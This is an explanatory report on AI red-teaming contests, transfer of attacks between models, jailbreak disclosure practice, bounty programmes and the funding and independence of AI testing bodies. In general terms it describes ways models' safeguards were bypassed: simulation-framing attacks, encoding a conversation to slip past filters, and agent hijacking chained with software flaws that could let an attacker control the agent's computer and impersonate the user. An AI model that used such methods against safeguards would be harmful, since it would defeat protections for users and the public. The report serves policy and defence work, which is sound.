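After the contest, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten robust models usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results from the 2025 contest showed the same tendency.

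Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to get past strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Some support for this comes from 63 nearly identical attacks that all told the agent it was inside a simulation. They worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

But the pattern could arise because the 44 attacks come from the minority of scenarios in which anyone beat Opus 4.5, and those may be the scenarios where every model is easiest to attack. Entrants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. A fairer test would compare attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenario.

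Whatever the cause, the result is bad news for researchers who can only work on open models. Carnegie Mellon's 2023 method of developing attacks on open models and transferring them to commercial ones now looks much less promising against the most robust models. An attacker would do better to start with the most robust model, since an attack that works on it will probably work on others.

### Robustness and capability

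More capable models weren't consistently harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on the GPQA science test for 13 models and found a weak correlation of −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. The correlation accounts for about 10% of the variation, roughly what the UK institute found in its own comparison.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that robustness did not increase uniformly with capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among the three Claude models, however, the more capable ones were more robust. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more than capability.

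Models have improved since. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contests succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The paper also found that stronger attackers still got through, as in the US centre's hijacking study. Reflection AI says Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times. This should keep the attacks more current than those in a fixed list.

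### Who enters, and for what

Anyone can enter these contests, but a few people do most of the work. In the third, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and four people were each the sole source of one of the five main families of reusable attacks. Open entry is still useful because the organisers couldn't have known in advance who those 50 would be.

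Prizes influence which attacks people look for. The 2025 contest rewarded the number of successes, speed and being the first to beat a model, which encourages people to reuse a trick that works. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, but a criminal has no reason to care about length. The sums are also small. The third contest paid less than $5 per successful attack on average, so a professional who found a valuable one might keep it or sell it instead.

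The sponsors' models were among the targets. Anthropic proposed the third contest, and its models did best. The result may still be sound, because entrants didn't know which model they were attacking, programs checked most of the harmful actions, and both government institutes commented on the scoring. But companies helped design the scenarios, and most models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have affected some more than others. Participating companies also receive the attacks on their models and can train on them. Training on them makes the models safer, but could give those companies an advantage in later rounds if the attacks are similar.

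The two government institutes received the full data, while the public got only Gray Swan's testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model. Withholding the other attacks is a sensible way to keep them from criminals, and researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model on them. But the withheld attacks include those that worked on Opus 4.5, so outsiders can't check the most striking transfer result for themselves.

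## What happens to a flaw after it is found?

Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that had worked on their models and kept most of those attacks from the public. A researcher working alone who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report one, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Repairs go more smoothly when the tester already works with the developer, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did with both companies in 2025.

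### From discovery to publication

In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a browser. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what happened after AISI found one set of universal jailbreaks that got past the models OpenAI uses to monitor conversations.

AISI found these jailbreaks partly by hand and partly with automated attacks. OpenAI gave it help that no criminal would get. The company provided unreleased versions of the safeguards, let the testers read the monitors' chains of thought and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

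AISI reported the jailbreaks to OpenAI privately, among more than a dozen detailed reports. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI used the jailbreaks to strengthen its monitors and to test whether the changes worked. Other flaws needed different repairs. Some product settings, for example, let harmful material in or out unchecked, so OpenAI changed them.

AISI then attacked the strengthened system, and the cycle continued until GPT-5 came out in August. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An attacker would probably have lost an ordinary account before finishing.

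OpenAI published its account on September 12, about four months after the testing began. It described the kinds of flaw and repair but not the jailbreaks. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a notice from NIST (2025) both refer readers to the companies for details. The public therefore has to rely mainly on the company whose product had the flaws. According to OpenAI, AISI agrees that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but neither has published figures from before and after the repairs.

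### Why a jailbreak is harder to repair than a bug

The US government's testing centre also attacked ChatGPT Agent that summer and found two traditional security vulnerabilities. They looked useless at first because other protections blocked them. The team then combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

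An engineer can often trace a software bug to a few lines of code, change them and run the attack again to check that it fails. A model's refusals don't come from particular lines of code. CSET explains that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes these models, which makes their flaws harder to pinpoint, though they can be easy to exploit. A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but has to guess how many variations of the attack the repair will stop.

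Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives examples of narrow and broad repairs. Government testers found that certain false statements in a prompt could get harmful content past an early filter, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also found a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful conversation so that the filters missed it. Blocking that one encoding would have left others open, so Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of such attacks.

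A repair can also make a model less useful. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls after learning of the report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against an attack designed to beat it. Anthropic says the US centre tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

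A jailbreak found in one model may work on rival models that share no code with it. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on security research, argued in May 2026 that companies therefore have to coordinate their response to universal jailbreaks. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability that affects several AI services to report it to each company separately. A company that publishes its fix early may expose the others.

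Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The attacks combined simple techniques that were already public, and a developer could hardly block so many combinations one at a time. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, and they dispute Google's view that these repairs need long-term work.

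### How serious is a jailbreak?

The Amazon report led to export controls, but Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the industry had no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

Anthropic has since proposed one for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things:

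- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets a 0 whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. Before then, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale therefore measures how much danger a jailbreak adds, not how good the safeguards are. A model with terrible safeguards could score only zeros if competing models had equally dangerous abilities.

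The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has published a similar scale for all developers. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then. A common scale would make companies' grades easier to compare, but a company could still understate its own problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert.

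### What the UK agencies recommend

Software companies have long accepted reports of vulnerabilities from strangers, and many pay for them through bug bounties. In AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre considered how far this approach suits AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they broadly welcomed the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had started.

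They recommend that a developer first look for weaknesses itself and deal with the ones it finds, so that outsiders don't spend time reporting problems it could have found alone. The programme should define what counts as a success, and reports should have unique identifiers and be easy to reproduce. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they also want developers to have mature security management first, since otherwise nobody may handle the reports properly.

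The two agencies warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They leave several hard questions open, including how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models and how to judge an attack's severity without knowing where customers use the model.

### Who keeps the shared records?

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has been a neutral coordinator for software security since 1988. It takes reports of vulnerabilities, arranges fixes with all the affected companies and then publishes advisories, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. The institute set up a separate AI security incident response team in 2023. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports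 about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) describes existing efforts to catalogue AI vulnerabilities and incidents as fragmented. The main public records do quite different jobs.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government | Attackers' goals and techniques, with real cases and countermeasures |
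| *Adversarial Machine Learning* | NIST | Definitions and classes of attacks and defences |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP, a non-profit for software security | Ten leading risks in products built on language models, with advice |
| AILuminate | MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities | Benchmarks of safety and resistance to jailbreaks |
| Vulnerability notes | CERT/CC | Flaws in particular products and how to fix them |
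| AI Incident Database | The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Publicly reported harms |
| AI Vulnerability Database | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit | Cases that users submit on security, ethics and performance |

Developers can't see the official test prompts in AILuminate's safety benchmark. Its jailbreak benchmark compares a model's safety with and without an attack. This helps buyers compare products, but the attacks don't adapt to a model's defenses.

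ATLAS and OWASP both cover agent hijacking but organise it differently. ATLAS lists direct and indirect versions separately under its entry for prompt injection, and hijacking is the indirect one. Each entry is a step that an attacker might combine with others. An investigator could record the water company's incident as a planted invoice, then an indirect injection, then stolen passwords.

OWASP puts prompt injection first on its 2025 list of ten risks. It includes both hijacking and jailbreaks under that heading, and recommends measures such as giving the model fewer permissions and requiring a person to approve risky actions. The water company's engineers might also find their mistake under "excessive agency", another risk on the list, because the agent had access to passwords it didn't need. OWASP later published a separate list for agents, which begins with "agent goal hijack".

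ATLAS is more useful for reconstructing an attack, and OWASP's list for deciding what to fix. The difference also affects statistics, because a count of "prompt injections" based on OWASP's list can include both users jailbreaking a chatbot and strangers hijacking someone else's agent. These attacks need different defences.

### Should researchers publish their attacks?

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the company to fix it, lets other developers check their own models, and lets outsiders verify that the flaw was real. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers.

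That view is harder to apply to jailbreaks. A software exploit may take skill to use, whereas anyone can paste a jailbreak into a chatbot. If the fix blocks only the published wording, readers can look for variations. Developers also can't fix every copy of an open-weight model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that it isn't safe to post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. They object mainly to non-disclosure agreements that never expire. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons prohibits participants from disclosing them without its consent, even after they are fixed. The agreement for OpenAI's equivalent bounty covers all prompts, findings and communications. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a rival company whose model has the same weakness, even though Anthropic asks for separate reports to each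 affected company.

They propose that such agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed. They also want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected developers. Both authors have a stake in this, since they find jailbreaks themselves. Still, their proposal would protect the dangerous details about as well as the current agreements do, so the extra secrecy in those agreements mostly protects companies' reputations.

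Under its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the non-profit Transluce normally tells the developer about a security flaw first and publishes it within 60 days, or later if both sides agree and the developer is making a real effort to fix it. Transluce withholds details that would mainly help attackers, such as instructions for making weapons. It may also keep some of its attack prompts from the developer, because a developer that trained on all of them could appear to have fixed the whole problem.

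Transluce handles flaws such as flattery or manipulation of users separately, deciding case by case whether to warn the developer first. Publishing these flaws quickly can help people choose a safer product and gives criminals little they can use.

It is harder to decide whether to publish an attack method, such as AISI's automated Boundary Point Jailbreaking, than a single jailbreak. Other testers can use a published method to check new safeguards, but an attacker might use it to produce a new jailbreak after each repair. A 60-day deadline also makes less sense when nobody knows how to fix the underlying problem.

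### What developers offered in 2026

Many AI companies aren't ready to receive reports. Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. The table shows what Barton-Cooper and Gleave found at the leading developers in August 2026.

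| Developer | Where to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (hacking) | An open programme for Fable 5 | No payment or non-disclosure agreement, and researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing |
| Anthropic (weapons) | A bounty for accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI (weapons) | A bounty for accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No promise of action |
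| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Outside its bounty programme |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | Jailbreaks fall outside its disclosure programme |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Staff shortages might explain this, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also fear creating a record that someone could use against them in court.

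OpenAI handles agent hijacking better. In March 2026, it opened a public bounty for attacks that hijack a user's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful, provided they work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). That threshold keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it is high, since an attacker can repeat a hijacking that works 10% of the time. Even the US centre's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about 50% of the time, would only just have qualified.

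### Legal protection for good-faith research

Testing a model's safeguards usually means asking for things the developer's rules prohibit, so researchers risk a ban, which can end a project even if nobody goes to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

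The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, as CyberScoop recounts. It is less clear whether similar protections cover someone who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice, partly because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard terms that authorise good-faith testing of AI systems and give testers legal protection. But a company's promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies.

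*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten bills protects people who use AI in security research. Their work is related to research on AI security and safety, and they often need to ask models about attacks. The public also can't rely on developers to disclose problems themselves, because no broad US law requires them to reveal dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains.

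Companies reasonably object to a blanket exemption, because a criminal's request can look exactly like a researcher's. For this reason, Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from helping with many legitimate security tests until it has a better way to limit access to people it trusts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes protecting researchers only if they test under published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive data. In a dispute, researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers can offer much of this protection without waiting for a law. They can publish permission to test, name a channel for reports and promise not to retaliate against people who use it.

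## Who pays for these groups, and how independent are they?

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays its staff, who gives it access to models, and who can stop it from publishing. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls the institute the best-funded government body of its kind, but its funding did not help when others controlled the models.

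### Where the money comes from

The sums in this table cover different periods, so they are a better guide to each group's scale than to its exact rank.

| Body | Money | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| US centre | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | Congress and a federal technology fund |
| UK institute | About £66 million a year | The UK government |
| The UK institute's Alignment Project | £27 million in total | The UK government and partners, including OpenAI |
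| METR | About $17 million, committed in 2024 | Private donors, through the Audacious Project |
| Center for AI Safety | About $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023 | Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving |

In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. In July, Transformer had reported that the UK institute had almost six times the US centre's funding. Both can be right, because Transformer counted half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* gives the UK institute's funding as £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is 8.6 times the US centre's $10 million without the loan, and 5.7 times the $15 million with half the loan included. The column also says that the institute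 got £240 million from the government in 2025, which presumably covers several years.

The UK institute has used its money to hire. Its technical team had just over 30 people in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute. It has since grown to over 100 and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the science ministry's annual report, DSIT (2026). Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre.

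The US centre's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios of the White House science office told Congress in July that the centre could use more money, partly because the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million and proposed that amount in an amendment, but he withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources say he withdrew it because a House rule capped the sum at $20 million.

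The UK institute also funds outside research. In February 2026, it announced the first 60 projects in its Alignment Project, which had £27 million in total funding. If all of that went to these projects, each would get £450,000 on average. Part of the money comes from partners, including OpenAI, whose models the institute tests. The institute also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and the voice company ElevenLabs. These arrangements don't amount to companies paying for their own tests, but a tester that relies on a company for several things has more to lose by annoying it.

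METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The Audacious Project, which pools gifts from wealthy donors, committed about $38 million to a joint programme of METR and RAND, including $17 million for METR.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in this field, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and some of the groups he supports evaluate the company. Readers of a favourable evaluation could reasonably want to know about this connection, though it isn't evidence that he has influenced a result. Coefficient Giving also funds some of the journalism about the field, including Transformer, which discloses it as its primary funder.

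### What a voluntary agreement gives

When Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the US centre in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. The UK institute has its own agreements with the major developers. Unlike the European Commission, neither body can force a company to hand over a model.

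Such an agreement offers little protection, as the events of September 2026 showed. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request to hold models back came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared new models with other countries, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

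Anthropic did not give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to certain US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. British officials played down the dispute. A delay of that length might do little harm if the company also waits to release the model. Otherwise, the institute loses the chance to find a flaw before the public gets the model. The agreements gave the institute no way to insist on access, and the pressure came from a government that had promised in 2024 to share access to models with it.

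Even when a developer cooperates, testers may have little time. METR received OpenAI's o3 about three weeks before its release in April 2025. Trump's executive order gives the US government at most 30 days. A few weeks is enough to run many automated tests at once, but people still have to read the transcripts, follow up on strange results and check whether a fix works. The UK institute spent about three months in 2025 repeatedly attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards.

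OpenAI could cut non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and government officials stopped the US centre's reports. According to Hindustan Times, the centre had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers because it was a civilian agency, but analysts thought this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

An agreement could deal with much of this in advance by setting a minimum testing period, listing what the company may remove from a report, and letting the tester say publicly that it wasn't given access to a model. A company with nothing to hide would lose very little by accepting the last term.

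### Do testers go easy on the companies?

An AI company may withhold its next model from an evaluator that embarrasses it. The Associated Press points out that the largest AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. METR has admitted that a similar worry affected its report on the Hugging Face attack.

Still, outside testers have published many findings that companies would have preferred to keep quiet, such as the UK institute's on GPT-6 Astra and METR's on OpenAI's agents. Companies publish some of the testers' findings themselves. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none from the US centre.

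This is good evidence that access doesn't silence evaluators, but it can't show that they report everything. If an evaluator found ten serious flaws and left out the two that would embarrass the company most, readers would see eight harsh findings and conclude that the evaluator isn't afraid of the company. An evaluator may also decide not to ask for a test that the company would dislike, which leaves no trace.

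OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, and Hindustan Times reports that the company discussed preserving the centre's power with administration officials. A company may want a respected tester to exist because it can reassure customers. OpenAI may also have preferred the centre to the alternative in June 2026, a process led by security agencies that might have delayed releases. Neither motive would make the centre's measurements wrong, but a company that campaigns for a tester probably doesn't expect the tester to cause it much trouble.

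Government testers also depend on political support, which this criticism tends to leave out. The US centre is publicly funded and doesn't need a company's money, but the White House could still silence it, sideline it or bury its test results. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* notes that when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name the centre among the agencies involved.

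### Staff who come from the companies

The people best able to attack a frontier model have often helped to build one. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at the US centre, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. The UK institute has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics worry that such people will judge former colleagues too kindly, or that they will hope to return to a company later.

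The White House removed Collin Burns as director of the US centre in April 2026. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to Tom's Hardware, he moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job. It cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The month before, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons.

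The Commerce Department gave a milder account. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official thanks Burns for his willingness to serve and says the department decided to move in a different direction. The article says Burns was still onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

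If the concern was that Burns would favour Anthropic, this was a poor way to deal with it. He had already given up his financial stake, and the centre could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic's models. The reported concern seems to have had at least as much to do with the administration's quarrel with the company. The episode may also have made it harder to recruit other experts from companies, because they could give up their equity and lose the job after four days, as Burns did.

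Giving up equity also addresses only past ties to companies, as does the European Commission's check on its outside experts' recent contracts. Kratsios wants talented people to join the centre for "tours of duty", so many will return to industry, and some may be testing a future employer's model. A waiting period before testers could join a company they had assessed would help, but it would make the job less attractive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the UK institute already pays less than the private sector.

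A British case shows how hard a conflict of interest can be to manage. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI, and used to advise the prime minister on AI. In 2026, Anthropic appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he planned to keep his ARIA position. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in September that this created "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

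Her last question applies to testing bodies too. Recusal works well for someone who occasionally has to skip a decision, but badly for a senior official at an institute that tests only a handful of companies. Sitting out everything that affects one of them, including comparisons with its rivals, would leave the official little to do. Onwurah's letter raises questions but doesn't establish that Clifford did anything improper.

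Banning former company staff from testing would still be a mistake. A tester who has never trained a large model may not know where safeguards are likely to be weak, and would have to rely more on what the company says. It would be more useful to publish testers' financial interests and have people with different backgrounds review the findings.

### Extreme risks and everyday harms

The third common criticism is that a few donors, worried mainly about catastrophes, decide what the whole field studies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes a version of this argument about government, reporting that Jason Matheny, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, brought in staff who pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Some people saw a conflict of interest because Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit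 funded by a major investor in Anthropic.

Shared funding is a good reason to look closely at these groups, but it is weak evidence that the donor directed them. People who fear the same risks often take money from the same donors and recommend similar policies without being told to. Donors probably have more influence earlier, when they choose which researchers can afford to work in the field at all.

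Government money can also narrow the agenda. When the UK institute changed its name, the science minister, Kyle (2025), said it focuses on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse already affect many people, but his examples did not include discrimination, privacy or ordinary unreliability.

In May 2026, the MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that the institute's pre-release tests had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, as Westminster Brief records. It isn't clear that the institute's priorities were to blame, because it couldn't have blocked the release even if it had found the problem. The case supports giving testers more power at least as much as broadening their agenda, and Dodds went on to mention calls for mandatory vetting.

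The UK government answers that other bodies deal with such harms. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). By the time Dodds spoke, the government had also taken powers to bring more chatbots under the law on illegal content. This division of work is reasonable if the regulators can test models themselves. Otherwise, they may find out about a flaw only after thousands of people have used it.

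Testing also has gaps for everyday tasks, not only for catastrophes and illegal images. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, says there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents behave in the real world, even when they only book a flight. Testers used to check whether the agent had booked the right flight, but that check can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

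The UK institute's grants suggest that it gives alignment research priority over systemic safety, which concerns AI's effects on society and its institutions. Its Alignment Project is worth £27 million. Before that, it chose 20 systemic safety projects through a call that offered up to £200,000 each, so those awards totalled at most £4 million if it kept to the limit. The comparison is rough because alignment research may need more computing and some of the £27 million came from partners.

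It is harder to show that one kind of work crowds out the other. A donor who fears human extinction might never have paid for a study of flight bookings. The two do compete for skilled people, since someone who spends a year attacking biological safeguards can't spend it testing an agent that handles benefit claims. But methods carry over from one to the other. A hijacking test that shows how an attacker could steal passwords from a power company can also show how one could steal a pensioner's bank details.

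### What the remedies would fix

The US executive order of June 2026 has the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for powerful models and decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that nobody outside the process could catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which do long-term work for government agencies, assess the models instead. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a centre run by MITRE, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

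These centres' agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from developers and have no stake in the result. Many already have secure buildings and staff experienced in AI and cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, because the order doesn't give any.

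This would largely remove the testers' financial dependence on companies and separate the assessor from the agency that sets the standard. It would do much less to reduce political pressure, because the research centres depend on government money. The benchmarks would stay classified, and companies would still submit models voluntarily.

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which would address the problem of shallow access. An evaluator who was there during training could ask questions before a problem reached the finished model, and might not have to rely on employees to retrieve records, as METR had to at OpenAI. But the company would still be the host, and working beside its staff every day could make an evaluator more sympathetic to them. The pledge will be much more useful if evaluators can publish without approval and the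 company can't quietly replace those who criticise it.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. Unlike a voluntary pledge, a legal duty prevents a company from choosing to go without an audit. But it doesn't by itself make the auditor independent. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy, a familiar problem in financial auditing. 2028 is also late for a technology moving this fast. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI agents will be able to complete tasks roughly ten times as long at the start of 2028 as at the end of 2026.

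A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by licensing auditors. According to Transformer, the bill would move the US centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, authorise $100 million for it and put it in charge of the licences. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Licensing could keep out firms that approve everything, if the centre had the staff and political freedom to revoke licences. Obernolte's narrower bill would write the centre into law, which would make it harder to abolish but wouldn't necessarily stop a president from replacing its director.

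California's approach is a registry of auditors. A registry makes it easier to see who does this work and, if its entry rules are demanding, to exclude unqualified people. It can't give a qualified auditor access to a model or stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor on the list.

Audits also need a common definition, because a two-day review of documents and a three-month attack on a model could both be called audits. AVERI, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, develops auditing standards. It proposes four levels of assurance for frontier AI audits, from a time-limited check of a system to continuous verification that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. Customers and insurers could then ask which level a company had reached. Companies don't have to meet the standards unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires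 it, and the higher levels depend on access that companies have rarely given anyone.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the UK institute help build a British auditing industry. The institute would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, the national body that approves certifiers and laboratories, could certify firms that met them. Auditors could then have paying customers other than AI developers, such as hospitals and power companies, which would want to hear about flaws. But the institute would be promoting British testing firms while setting the standard for their work, and those aims could conflict.

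In December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, argued that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Such a condition would give the institute some of the leverage it lacked in September, because a company that refused to comply could lose British customers. It wouldn't help with a model that a company keeps for US organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.
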